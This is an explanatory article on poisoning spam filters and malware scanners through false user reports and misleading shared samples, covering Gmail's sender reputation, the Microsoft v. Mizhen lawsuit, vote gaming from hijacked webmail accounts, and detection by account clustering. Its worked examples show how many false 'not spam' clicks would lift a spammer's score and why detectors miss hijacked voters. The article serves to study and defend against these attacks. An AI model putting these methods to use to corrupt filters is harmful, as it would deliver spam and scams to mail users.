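# Poisoning of spam filters and malware scanners through user reports and shared samples

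## How filters and scanners learn from outsiders

In June 2010 Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail, its free webmail service. According to Microsoft's account in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand so that Hotmail's filter would come to treat it as legitimate.

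Spam filters and malware scanners both learn partly from people outside the companies that run them. Mail providers train their filters on what users mark as "spam" or "not spam". Antivirus companies build detections partly from files that people upload to shared services such as VirusTotal, a Google-owned site that scans each file with many companies' products. Anyone with a mailbox or a file to upload can therefore try to corrupt what these systems learn, which security researchers call poisoning.

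### Examples, labels and errors

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes (here spam and wanted mail) using rules it learns from examples in a process called training. Each example has a label, the class assigned to it by a user's click, an analyst's decision or another program's output. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, represents the examples as a set *D* of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a message and *y* its label. Training adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters *w* to make the error on *D* small, usually with a penalty that keeps the rules from fitting *D* too closely.

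Malware scanners that use machine learning work the same way, except that they classify files as malicious or harmless. Scanners also rely on signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious files. Analysts and automatic tools derive signatures from samples, the files that a company collects or receives for analysis. Someone who can add misleading samples to that collection can corrupt either signatures or trained models.

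A classifier makes a false positive when it labels a harmless message or file as spam or malware, and a false negative when it labels spam or malware as harmless. Companies care about both, but reducing one tends to increase the other. For example, a filter strict enough to stop every scam will also send some job offers to the spam folder.

### Why companies need the outside help

The volume alone is hard to picture. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails every minute, according to Google, or about 14 billion a day. Google also puts the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail stops at more than 99.9 percent. Taken together, the two figures still leave room for several thousand bad messages a minute to arrive. Those are exactly the messages the filter got wrong, so Google has to hear about many of them from the people who received them. (The percentage itself presumably leans on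 such reports, since nobody counts the spam that nobody noticed.)

According to Google's help page *Report spam in Gmail*, Google receives a copy of any message that a user reports or moves to the spam folder, and may analyse it. Gmail gets better at identifying similar mail as the user reports more spam. Users can also correct Gmail by clicking "Not spam" on a message in the spam folder. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) wrote that by late 2024 a new language model was reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. This suggests that Google had closely reviewed few reports before then.

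Antivirus companies have fewer items to judge than spam filters do, but each one is harder. Kaspersky, a Russian company, detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7 percent more than in 2024, according to its report *The number of the year* (2025). No company sees every new file first, so they share samples. VirusTotal says it began as an exchange in which anyone could send in a suspicious file and get back a report with the verdicts of several antivirus scanners, while the antivirus companies got new samples in return. Each company's scanner on the site is called an engine. Under the service's former terms, preserved in VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service*, partners would receive each sample immediately and use the results to improve their own systems. The arrangement is meant to get samples to companies quickly, but it spreads misleading files just as fast.

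The attacks also keep changing. In *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse* (2018), Elie Bursztein, an anti-abuse researcher at Google, compared phishing pages with animals. Someone building a cat classifier can collect pictures once, because cats will look roughly the same for centuries, but phishing pages change quickly. At the time, 97 percent of the malicious attachments that Gmail blocked on a given day differed from those of the day before. Google's Workspace security whitepaper gives a more recent figure of 63 percent, but it counts malicious documents, so the two figures do not show a trend. Because examples go out of date quickly, Google has to keep retraining on fresher data that somebody has to supply and label.

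Good labels are also scarce, because attackers disguise what they send and even honest people disagree about what spam is. Bursztein gives the example of mailing lists, which many Gmail users join willingly, lose interest in, and later report as spam. In 2015 Gmail added an easier way to unsubscribe and to block senders, partly to keep such cases out of the spam reports. Because honest users already send many unreliable reports, deliberate false ones are harder to detect.

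### Poisoning and evasion

Evasion, which means disguising one item so that an unchanged classifier misjudges it, is older and simpler than poisoning. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), the last post in the same series, describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added an invisible part in front, full of reputable domain names, so that the message would look respectable to the filter while the reader saw only the spam.

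Poisoning corrupts the examples or labels the system learns from, so that its later decisions change. In Bursztein's Gmail example, groups of spammers report large amounts of mail like their own as "not spam". In the notation above, poisoning adds to *D* or falsifies part of it, which changes *w* at the next retraining, whereas evasion alters *x* and leaves *w* unchanged.

Evasion and poisoning can look identical from the inbox, since either way spam arrives. But evasion works only for messages that carry the disguise, and it stops working once the filter learns the trick. Biggio and Roli trace one race between spammers and defenders. Spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for and padded messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they moved the text into images, and when defenders began extracting text from the images, spammers covered the images with noise. At each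 step, defenders collected the new trick, labeled it and updated the filter. Poisoning attacks this updating process. The more often a company retrains on fresh outside data to keep up with evasion, the more chances a poisoner gets to influence the result. A company could prevent poisoning completely by never learning from outsiders, but its filter would soon be useless against evasion.

### What an outside contributor can do

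Much of the research on poisoning assumes a far stronger attacker than an ordinary email user. In Biggio and Roli's standard formulation, the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and computes the most damaging examples to add by working out how training on each candidate would change the classifier. They demonstrated this on a classifier for the handwritten digits 0, 4 and 9, trained on 200 clean images. Nobody outside Google has Gmail's training set, and Gmail's filter learns from far more than 200 examples.

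The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists six capabilities that matter in attacks on predictive AI systems, which include spam filters and malware classifiers (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An outside contributor, who can only add votes, messages or files, has only some of them.

| Capability | Someone with mail accounts | Someone who uploads files |
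|---|---|---|
| Adding training data | Yes: messages and votes | Yes: files |
| Choosing the labels | Yes, for votes from their own accounts | Usually not: engines and analysts decide |
| Shaping the items that the classifier will judge later | Yes, for mail they send | Yes, for files they build |
| Querying the finished system | Yes: a test message lands in one folder or the other | Yes: the report shows many engines' verdicts |
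| Changing the model's parameters | No | No |
| Changing the training code | No | No |

An insider, or an intruder with access to the training run, also has the capabilities in the last two rows. Such a person could relabel or delete other people's examples, or tamper with a third-party library or the random number generator used in training, which are among the possibilities Vassilev and colleagues mention. An outside contributor can only add examples, and the company decides whether to use them, give them little weight, or throw them away.

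As the row on labels shows, the two routes differ in who controls the label. A false "not spam" vote is a form of label flipping, in which the attacker supplies training examples with wrong labels. Someone who uploads a file normally has no such vote. Vassilev and colleagues use this case to explain clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. In their example, attackers submit files to threat intelligence platforms, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then label them. An uploader who wants a wrong label has to build a file that leads somebody else to assign it. That takes more skill than casting a false vote, but one success may have a wider effect because other companies can adopt the verdict.

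How much data an outsider has to add depends on the goal. Reducing a classifier's overall performance by flipping labels may take a large percentage of the training data, as Vassilev and colleagues note. Changing its decision on a few chosen items can take only several examples, provided the attacker controls the labels. A spammer's false votes need to outnumber only the other votes about one campaign, not all the votes at Gmail or Hotmail. But every honest recipient can vote too, and a campaign worth running has many recipients, which would explain why somebody might want millions of accounts.

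### The two aims

An attacker can try to get bad items accepted or good items rejected. Bursztein calls the first model skewing. The attacker pollutes the training data so that the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it blocks shifts in the attacker's favour. Successful skewing produces false negatives. The false reports at Gmail are one example, and teaching a scanner to pass a particular malicious program would be another.

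In feedback weaponization, the attacker abuses a feedback mechanism so that the system treats somebody else's legitimate content as abusive. Bursztein lists the motives as taking down competitors, revenge, and covering one's own tracks, and cites a 2017 case in which 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein classes this as data poisoning, which uses the term loosely, because one-star ratings can lower an app's ranking without any classifier learning from them. Feedback weaponization covers every system in which complaints lead to penalties, whether or not the system trains on them. In email, an attacker can use many accounts to report a competitor's newsletter as spam. In the antivirus industry, an attacker can alter a harmless program to look malicious, so that detections made from the altered file also flag the original.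 Kaspersky has been accused of planting such files for its rivals to find, and has denied it.

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the kind of damage they do, and its categories only partly match Bursztein's two. An integrity violation forces a system to produce the outputs the attacker wants. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's reliable access to the service. The third category, privacy, covers theft of data or models and hardly matters here. Model skewing is an integrity violation, and usually what Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, because the spammer wants to get one kind of mail through, not to break the filter for everybody. If the classifier misbehaves only on items that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger, the attack is a backdoor. A backdoor requires control over some of the training data and over the items classified later, and the table shows that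 outsiders can have both.

In the classification used by Vassilev and colleagues, feedback weaponization can be either an integrity violation or an availability attack. Getting one company's newsletter blocked is an integrity violation because it is targeted. Causing so many false positives that people stop trusting the filter is an availability attack. They also put the first published poisoning attack on a spam filter in this second category. In that 2008 attack, researchers trained the filter on spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail. Biggio and Roli define an integrity violation as escaping detection while the system otherwise runs normally, and an availability violation as damaging what legitimate users get from the system, so blocking a single newsletter looks more like an availability violation. The disagreement is only about terminology, but it is a good reason to check how many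 people's mail any "availability" attack affected.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires adversarial control over the training process. But their documented cases are Gmail's spam filter, VirusTotal, and Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and that Microsoft took down within a day. All three took in material from the public and kept updating on it, so the attackers did not need to break into anything, but they did need to supply enough misleading material and get the system to give it weight.

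## What a "not spam" click does to a mail filter

When a Gmail user clicks "Not spam" on a message in the spam folder, the message moves to the inbox. The click also raises a score that Gmail keeps for the sender, and it can become a label in the data from which Gmail learns its rules. A spammer who controls the account clicks "Not spam" to affect other people's mail, since moving a message within that account gains the spammer nothing.

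### The sender's score

Gmail's sender reputation score dates from the service's early years. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) described "a simple formula" by which Google turned a domain's record into a reputation. Mike Hearn, who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, later summarised the method in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014), a post to a mailing list on encrypted messaging. According to Hearn, the score runs from 0 (always spam) to 100 (perfectly good), and a score of 70 means Gmail classifies about 30 percent of the sender's mail as spam. The score is a moving average, so it follows the sender's behaviour over time.

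The filter counts its own verdicts automatically as evidence, and it also counts users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam". The clicks carry much more weight, so they can correct the filter's mistakes. Hand-written rules have no such correction. Hearn recalls that one of them made Gmail discard the mail of an Italian woman, Olivia Gradina, evidently because her first name and surname together contain "Viagra".

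A domain's score is only useful if strangers cannot send mail under its name, so Gmail checked senders' identities in two ways. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and under DomainKeys, the sending server signs each message. If a domain had published no list, Gmail guessed one. Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, a reader's summary of Taylor's paper, reports that Gmail could authenticate 74 percent of wanted mail in one of these ways, but only about 40 percent of spam.

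Once Gmail knows the sender, it looks up the score. Metro gives example thresholds of 5 and 80. Mail from senders below 5 goes to the spam folder, mail from senders above 80 goes to the inbox, and the rest goes to a statistical filter that examines the message further. Few senders fall in the middle. Spam domains cluster around zero and good ones, more loosely, between 90 and 100, according to passages of the paper that Gmail's creator quoted in a blog post, *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007). eBay's score of 98.2 was high enough for Gmail to let its mail through automatically.

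When the filter files a sender's mail as spam, it counts its own verdict as evidence against the sender, which makes it more likely to file the next message as spam. Taylor argued that users would break this cycle. Google knew that the domains at zero were spammy, Taylor wrote, because "if our users disagreed with us, they would unmark spam on them". This reasoning treats the absence of "not spam" clicks as agreement. It holds as long as people look in the spam folder and the people who click there are honest.

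In 2007 Google published a second account, *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen. It reports that Gmail counted spam and nonspam from each internet (IP) address and domain, and passed the resulting score to the rest of the system. Hearn adds that Gmail went on to score other features of a message, such as the domains in its links. In *Google End-to-End plans* (2014), an earlier message to the same mailing list, Hearn estimated that the reputations of sending addresses and linked domains were enough to deal with perhaps 90 percent of spam or more, and that the text of messages mattered comparatively little.

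A filter that scores many features of a message makes a spammer's work harder, because a bad reputation spreads from one feature to another. If a link with a bad record appears in mail from an unknown address, the address gets a bad record too. A false "not spam" click presumably counts in favour of every scored feature of the message, but the spammer has to keep all of them in good standing at once.

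Other providers worked on similar scores. Bocharov and Goodman (2012), in *Spam filtration utilizing sender activity data*, a patent Microsoft applied for in 2006, compute a sender's reputation from counts of its past activity. At Yahoo, Libbey, Farmer and colleagues wanted to avoid waiting for the counts to build up. In *Detecting spam messages using rapid sender reputation feedback analysis* (2011), they observed that users report mail at a predictable pace, so a provider can estimate the final number of reports from the first few. If a tenth of all reports normally arrive in the first hour (an invented figure), a provider that receives 40 in that hour can expect 400 in total.

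The Yahoo design makes the same projection for "not spam" reports, so it also multiplies early false ones. To limit this, it adjusts each report by the reporter's "karma", a measure of trust in that user. Yahoo's engineers had designed this by 2007, according to a patent, but Yahoo Mail may not have used it.

### The click as a training label

Gmail calculates a sender's reputation score with simple arithmetic. Gmail also had a program that inferred new rules from examples, and users' clicks supplied many of the labels. Taylor and colleagues say that both the score and the learned rules "rely heavily" on users who report spam through the web interface. In the notation of the previous section, a "not spam" click gives a message *x* the label *y* = "wanted" when it would have been "spam". The next training run then shifts the parameters *w* slightly, which affects mail from any sender that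 shares features with *x*, including its words. Spammers can also exploit those words in other ways.

Taylor and colleagues give only an outline of the learning program, which combined features of decision trees with logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features of a message and converts the sum into a probability. Ordinary logistic regression is enough to show why a contradicting label matters so much. Let *p* be the probability of spam that the model assigns to a message, and let *y* be 1 if the label is "spam" and 0 if it is "wanted". When the model learns from that one message, each weight moves in proportion to

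*y* − *p*

multiplied by the value of the feature. Take a message that the model considers spam with probability 0.99. A label that confirms the verdict gives a difference of 0.01, and a "not spam" label gives −0.99. The contradicting label therefore pushes the weights 99 times as hard as a confirming one. A "not spam" click always contradicts the filter, because the button appears only on mail that the filter has put in the spam folder. Google's own program may well have damped the effect.

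### Why honest "not spam" clicks are scarce

Users report spam that reached the inbox and occasionally mark a good message in the spam folder as "not spam," so their labels are a biased sample that covers only the filter's mistakes. A classifier also needs examples of correct decisions, and Google had to pick those from mail that users had not labeled.

Taylor and colleagues explain how treating unmarked inbox mail as wanted mail can go wrong when a new spam campaign starts. If 40 percent of the recipients reported the campaign, the other 60 percent of the copies would enter Google's training data with the wrong label, and the program would learn that the campaign was legitimate. To avoid this, Google chose its examples using several rules of thumb, which the paper does not list. Google also found semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones,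 very useful.

The authors thought the problem was worse for mail in the spam folder, because many users hardly ever look there. This undercuts Taylor's argument of the year before, since a lack of corrections is little evidence that the filter was right if users rarely check the folder. Jackson (2007), a Gmail product manager, mentions in the post *How our spam filter works* having stopped checking the spam folder because no legitimate mail ever seemed to land there. People who downloaded their mail into another program did not see Gmail's buttons. Metro, who was one of them, had corrected the filter only a few times because it was inconvenient.

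Google also used these clicks to measure its filter's mistakes. On an undated public page, *So much time, so little spam*, it defined its false positives as the share of good mail that users reported as "Not spam", and told users that they should never have to look in the spam folder. If fewer users look there, they report fewer mistakes and the filter appears better. False clicks make it appear worse, because each one counts as a good message that Gmail wrongly filed as spam.

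The best published figures on the imbalance between "spam" and "not spam" reports come from *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009), which used 30 days of user reports from a large, unnamed email provider. Users in the sample sent about 1.5 million "this is spam" reports a day and about 30,000 "this is not spam" reports, a ratio of 50 to 1. A spammer who could send 3,000 false reports a day would add 0.2 percent to the spam reports but 10 percent to the "not spam" reports. Some of the 30,000 may already have come from spammers, who mostly want to report spam as non-spam, according to the paper.

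The imbalance is greater for a single campaign. Zheleva and colleagues grouped near-identical messages by a fingerprint that survives small changes in the text, and the 1.5 million daily spam reports fell into about 6,800 groups, an average of roughly 220 reports each. If the "not spam" reports were spread over the same number of groups, each group would get four or five. A few hundred false clicks on one campaign would far outnumber those.

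The votes were also hard to verify. Only about 15,000 of the 1.5 million daily spam reports concerned messages that the researchers could confidently label as spam. They had even less evidence for checking "not spam" votes, and they noted that a system for recognising honest ones is harder to build because ordinary users cast so few. They proposed trusting "not spam" votes only from people with a good record of reporting spam.

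None of this shows how much weight a provider gives "not spam" votes. A provider that knows these votes are rare could discount any sudden burst of them. But if it discounts the votes heavily, it loses its main way of learning that it has been blocking mail that someone wanted.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a simplified formula, not Gmail's. The formula starts from a published score of the same general kind. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) describes this score, which is meant for organisations that want to pool what they know about senders. For each period, the system divides the number of good messages from a sender by the total number from that sender. A message counts as good if the filter accepts it or if a user moves it out of the spam folder.

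Suppose that a spammer sends 10,000 messages in a day and the filter files all of them as spam. The spammer controls some of the receiving accounts and clicks "Not spam" in *C* of them. Let *k* be the number of automatic verdicts that one click is worth. The day's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, is then

100 × *kC* / (*kC* + 10,000 − *C*)

Hearn says that clicks weigh a lot more than automatic verdicts but doesn't say how much more, so the table shows the result for a click that counts as one verdict (*k* = 1) and for a click that counts as ten (*k* = 10).

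| False "not spam" clicks | Score, click worth one verdict | Score, click worth ten verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 5 | 34 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 91 |

With Metro's illustrative thresholds, a sender with no clicks stays in the spam folder. If a click counts as much as one verdict, 500 clicks bring the sender to the edge of the middle band, where the statistical filter takes over, and 5,000 clicks still leave it in that band. If a click counts as ten verdicts, 53 clicks are enough to leave the bottom band, and about 2,900 are enough to pass the upper threshold and send the mail straight to the inbox. Giving clicks more weight lets a few honest users rescue a newsletter, but it also lets a spammer get out of the spam folder with fewer clicks.

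Hearn describes the general attack, in which spammers open free accounts and mark their own mail as "not spam", and says it is "not a theoretical problem". He wrote in 2014 that a Russian shop sold Hotmail and Outlook accounts at $10 per thousand, and that Gmail accounts cost about ten times as much after years of work to stop bulk sign-ups. At those prices, 5,000 Hotmail accounts would have cost about $50, and 5,000 Gmail accounts about $500. The spammer would also have had to send real messages to the accounts, since Gmail counts only mail that it has handled.

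Real recipients also affect a sender's score once its mail reaches them. Suppose a sender has passed the upper threshold and its next 10,000 messages all reach strangers' inboxes. Hearn explains that most "not spam" reports are implicit, because the system counts an unmarked message in the sender's favour. If 200 recipients click "Report spam" and each click counts as ten verdicts, the day's score is 9,800 / (9,800 + 2,000), or 83, and the sender's mail keeps going to the inbox. About 244 complaints, from 2.4 percent of the recipients, would push the score below 80. The spammer needed far more clicks to reach the inbox, so honest users can bring the score back down, but only after the spam has arrived.

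The day's score is not the whole reputation, because these systems average over time. Singaraju and Kang combine the old reputation with the new period's result:

*R*(new) = *αR*(old) + (1 − *α*) × (good messages / all messages)

The factor *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. Suppose the spammer makes 5,000 clicks a day, each worth ten verdicts, and starts from a reputation of 0. With *α* at 0.8, the reputation is 18 after one day and passes 80 only on the tenth. With *α* at 0.2, it reaches 73 on the first day and 87 on the second. With a higher *α*, the spammer therefore has to keep clicking for longer, but the filter also takes longer to react when a sender turns bad. If every message from then on counted as spam, the reputation would take 13 days to fall from 81 to below 5 with *α* at 0.8, and two days to fall from 87 to below 5 with *α* at 0.2.

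Gmail's first reputation system recalculated scores in batches and took hours to settle, according to Hearn, so Google replaced it with one that updates them continuously. Google had little choice, because Gmail has to let mail from unknown senders through to learn about them, and spammers try to finish a campaign before the score reflects it. Hearn considered even three minutes too slow. Faster updates stop ordinary spam sooner but also let false votes take effect sooner.

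### What Google discloses

Google now gives companies that send bulk mail some data on how Gmail users and filters respond to them. As of August 2026, Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* listed a spam rate, the percentage of a sender's messages that recipients manually mark as spam, and quality ratings for the sender's domain and IP addresses. The overview describes no matching figure for "not spam" clicks. According to *How does Google calculate spam rate and what does 'active users' mean* (2025), published by Suped, a company that sells email services, Google counts only messages delivered to the inboxes of engaged recipients. A sender whose mail nearly all goes to the spam folder could therefore show a low spam rate.

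A Google help page from 2024 lists four ratings, a much coarser scale than the old 0 to 100. Gmail almost always rejects mail from an IP address rated "Bad" or marks it as spam, and rarely marks mail from one rated "High" as spam. Google notes on the page that IP reputation is only one of thousands of signals, but doesn't explain there how much a click counts or how Gmail combines the signals. The language model that Google introduced in 2024 to review user reports adds another step between a click and the filter's decision, but in its announcement Google described reviewing reported spam, not mail that users had marked "not spam".

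The secrecy is deliberate, but it makes the filter's errors harder for users to correct. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting each user's spam folder with the doubtful messages first, which would have helped people find and correct those errors and so brought in more honest "not spam" clicks to outvote the false ones. They decided against it because spammers regularly send test messages to see whether they get through, and could have learned from a message's position how close it had come. Putting the spam score in each message's header would have helped people who read their mail in other programs, but it had the same drawback. Hearn likewise says that spam filters depend heavily on keeping their signals hidden. Gmail does show a brief reason at the top of each message in the spam folder, but the user still has to go and look.

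## False "not spam" votes at Hotmail and Yahoo Mail

In June 2010, Microsoft filed *Microsoft Corporation v. Boris Mizhen, et al.*, accusing a group of spammers of opening free accounts and voting for their own mail, a practice Hearn later described. In 2011, four researchers reported similar false votes at another webmail provider, probably Yahoo Mail, but these came from real people's hijacked accounts.

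### Microsoft v. Mizhen

Microsoft first sued Boris Mizhen, a Connecticut resident, over spam in 2003. He settled by paying $2 million and agreeing to leave Hotmail's users alone, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, had listed him for years, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010).

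The 2010 complaint, filed in federal district court in Seattle, accused Mizhen and others of breaking several laws, including CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) lists the other defendants as Dimitri Kovalsky, Muhommad Mohsan-ul Moula, the three men's companies, and several people whom Microsoft could not yet identify. Microsoft also named DeCaptcher.com, which sold solutions to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop software from opening accounts.

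Microsoft's complaint alleged that the defendants first joined two of its free services for bulk senders, the Junk E-Mail Reporting Program (JMRP) and Smart Network Data Services (SNDS), "under false pretense" to get detailed data about their own mail. They then used software and a hired team to open millions of Hotmail accounts, sent spam to those accounts, and had people mark it as "not spam". At its peak, the scheme moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes.

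That is very little compared with Hotmail's total traffic, which a Hotmail development manager put at 4 billion incoming messages a day in *Smart Network Data Services* (Gillum, 2006). But it is nearly seven times the 30,000 "not spam" reports a day that Zheleva and colleagues counted at their large, unnamed provider. If honest Hotmail users clicked "not spam" about as rarely as that provider's users, the defendants cast most of Hotmail's "not spam" votes.

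Hotmail's filter did learn from such votes. In *Fighting the war on spam*, the Hotmail team told users that the system got smarter every time they marked a message as junk or not junk. But a panel of users selected and invited by Hotmail provided labels that were harder to corrupt. According to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*, Microsoft picked a random message addressed to a panel member and asked that person whether it was junk. The answers went to SmartScreen, Hotmail's learning filter, among other systems. A spammer could not volunteer for the panel or choose which messages to judge. In *Spam phishing and other annoyances*, the Hotmail team gave "susceptibility to gaming" as one reason for measuring spam with the panel instead of the "Junk" button.

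In the last alleged step, an associate of Mizhen contacted Microsoft and argued that the blocked mail was not spam, citing statistics on how many people had moved it to their inboxes. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the mail. The false votes may therefore have influenced both the classifier and the people who could overrule it, and the published accounts don't separate the two effects.

Microsoft's *A quick overview of Outlook.com (Hotmail) sender support* later described a more cautious procedure for such requests, with automated checks and several levels of staff. Microsoft steers senders towards self-service tools such as SNDS because it receives an overwhelming number of requests and many spammers try to game the process. A successful sender gets only temporary relief, and Microsoft blocks the sender's address again if its reputation proves poor. This procedure would have limited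 the associate's gains, although a sender who kept up the false votes might also have maintained a good reputation.

It is unclear how the case ended. A search found no judgment, settlement or dismissal, and the accounts of the case date from the weeks after Microsoft filed, when Mizhen had not answered MediaPost's request for comment. The scheme therefore remains an allegation, though a detailed one that includes an admission Microsoft had little reason to invent, that the statistics misled its own staff.

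### What JMRP and SNDS gave to senders

Coverage of the lawsuit can give the impression that the defendants cast their votes through JMRP and SNDS. Scarrow, announcing the suit for Microsoft, described both in one sentence as ways to encourage people to report spam and to identify legitimate mail. An engineer on the company's anti-spam team went further in *Microsoft sues Hotmail spammers*, a post on a Microsoft blog, treating JMRP as the system that trains the filter on users' "spam" clicks.

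Microsoft's own pages for senders describe two programmes that send information from Microsoft to whoever runs the sending servers, and neither collects votes.

When a user marks a message as junk, JMRP gives the sender a copy of the full message, according to Microsoft's *Services for Senders and ISPs*. This is meant to let honest senders take people who don't want their mail off the list. They had good reason to do so, because Microsoft's *Improving E-mail Deliverability into Windows Live Hotmail* (2007) warned that if as little as 1 percent of customers complained, a sender might lose the ability to reach any of them. A spammer could use the same reports to drop the people who complain and go on mailing everybody else.

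SNDS supplies statistics for each IP address that a sender uses. To see them, the sender must prove control of the addresses by opening a confirmation link, which SNDS sends to one of the email contacts listed for those addresses in public records. This shows who runs the servers, but not whether anybody wants their mail. In 2006 SNDS had 2,500 users, mostly senders, who together accounted for 10 to 20 percent of Hotmail's incoming mail and complaints, according to Gillum.

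Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the complaint rate as the number of complaints divided by the number of recipients, and suggests keeping it below 0.3 percent. The page is more recent than the lawsuit, so some details may have changed. Copies sent to a spammer's own accounts would also count as recipients, which would lower the rate even without any "not spam" votes. SNDS also reports trap hits, which are messages to accounts that Microsoft maintains and that never ask for mail. Anything these accounts receive is probably spam.

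The most useful figure for a vote-rigger was probably the filter result. SNDS shows it as green if the filter judges less than 10 percent of the mail from an address to be spam, red if more than 90 percent, and yellow for anything between. Microsoft made the yellow band so wide because spammers can join SNDS too, and it didn't want to tell them too much. Even so, a sender whose address went from red to yellow after a few days of false votes would know that something had worked. Taylor and colleagues had decided against sorting Gmail's spam folder by how unsure the filter was about each message, because that would have given spammers the same kind of hint.

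The engineer also suggested in the post that joining SNDS made a sender's mail easier to deliver, and that a spammer could use this to send a few million messages before Microsoft noticed. On its pages for senders, Microsoft promises only data. The support overview says that nobody can get whitelisted (exempted from filtering), but it was written some years after the lawsuit.

Microsoft still runs both programmes, now through one website. It announced on *Outlook.com Smart Network Data Services* that from July 22, 2026 the data report would no longer include the number of trap hits, to protect its anti-abuse systems.

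### Votes from hijacked accounts

The Microsoft engineer was struck by how much manual work the Hotmail scheme took and doubted that many spammers would bother. But spammers can automate the voting. In 2011, *Spam or ham?*, by Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, reported that spammers were using bots, infected computers that they control remotely, to operate large collections of hijacked webmail accounts. The accounts sent spam and also voted "not spam" on spam they received. The researchers called this a vote gaming attack and studied it in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider.

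The purpose was the same as in the Hotmail case, and the votes let spammers' IP addresses keep sending for longer. The paper's abstract does not include a figure for the extra time.

It doesn't name the provider either, and neither does the abstract of Ramachandran's doctoral thesis, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), which covers the same attack. The provider was likely Yahoo Mail, though the evidence is circumstantial. Dasgupta worked at Yahoo's research laboratory at the time, and Weinberger, another of the four, had recently left it. Yahoo also had a problem with hijacked accounts soon afterwards. Virus Bulletin's *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts* (2013) found that, in the streams of legitimate mail it used for testing, about one in 115 messages from Yahoo was spam, compared with one in 325 from Hotmail and less than one in 4,800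 from Gmail. Most of the accounts sending this spam had been hijacked.

Ramachandran and colleagues identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts. A spammer who used each of them to vote just once a month would cast about 37,000 votes a day, more than all the "not spam" reports at Zheleva and colleagues' provider. An account that marks one message a month as "not spam" looks like a careful user's, so a provider that examines accounts one at a time has no reason to suspect it.

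### Why detectors of spam-sending accounts missed the voters

Ramachandran and colleagues argued that providers' existing methods for finding groups of accounts under common control could not catch vote gaming. *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009) shows why. It describes a system, tested on Hotmail's logs by researchers at Microsoft and Northwestern University, that looked for two signs that spammers had opened accounts in bulk to send mail.

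BotGraph first looked for bursts of new accounts. It kept a moving average of sign-ups from each IP address and raised an alarm when the number suddenly jumped. In two months of data, this caught over 20 million accounts. The method can't catch hijacked accounts, because their owners opened them at ordinary times, perhaps years earlier.

The second sign was shared login addresses. Hotmail limited how many messages an account could send in a day, so spammers needed many accounts and had to reuse them. On an average day there were about 50 such accounts for every bot. Bots also dropped out and new ones joined, so spammers kept reassigning accounts, and over time the same groups of accounts logged in from the same sets of IP addresses. Zhao and colleagues drew a graph in which each point is an account and a line joins two accounts that have logged in from enough of the same addresses. They counted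 addresses within one network as a single address, because ordinary people on one company's or internet provider's network often share them.

A result from the theory of random graphs explains why this separates spammers from everyone else. Let *n* be the number of accounts and *p* the probability that a line joins any two of them. The average number of lines per account is then

*d* = *n* × *p*

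If *d* is below 1, the graph almost certainly splits into tiny groups, the largest containing on the order of log *n* accounts. If *d* is above 1, a "giant component" containing a sizeable fraction of all the accounts very probably appears. Spammers' accounts were above that threshold, while normal users rarely formed groups of more than 100. BotGraph found over 26 million spammer accounts with a false positive rate of 0.44 percent.

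Vote gaming weakens these links. An account that votes now and then has no sending limit to run into, so the spammer has less need to move it from bot to bot. And if the bot happens to run on the owner's own computer, its logins come from the same place as the owner's. Zhao and colleagues deliberately designed BotGraph to spare legitimate users of infected computers, who would share only one address with the spammer's accounts. A hijacked account that only votes could look just like such a user. (Those that also send spam may still give themselves away by sending it.)

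### Finding the voters by their votes

Ramachandran and colleagues responded with a new clustering method, which groups accounts by similarity instead of judging each by itself. Ramachandran's thesis applies the same approach to spam-sending computers. Its SpamTracker system groups senders by the set of domains they write to, since a bot can't act independently of the rest of its botnet. Accounts that cast false votes are similarly constrained, because they are useful to a spammer only if they vote for that spammer's mail.

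An example with invented numbers and a much simpler rule than a provider would use shows how strong this constraint can be. Suppose a line joins two accounts if both have voted "not spam" on mail from at least three of the same IP addresses. Suppose 10,000 sending IP addresses have mail in users' spam folders, and each honest user votes "not spam" on mail from five of them, chosen at random. The probability that two honest users overlap on three or more addresses is about six in ten billion. Among 10 million honest users, *d* is about 0.006, so almost none of them are joined to another honest user.

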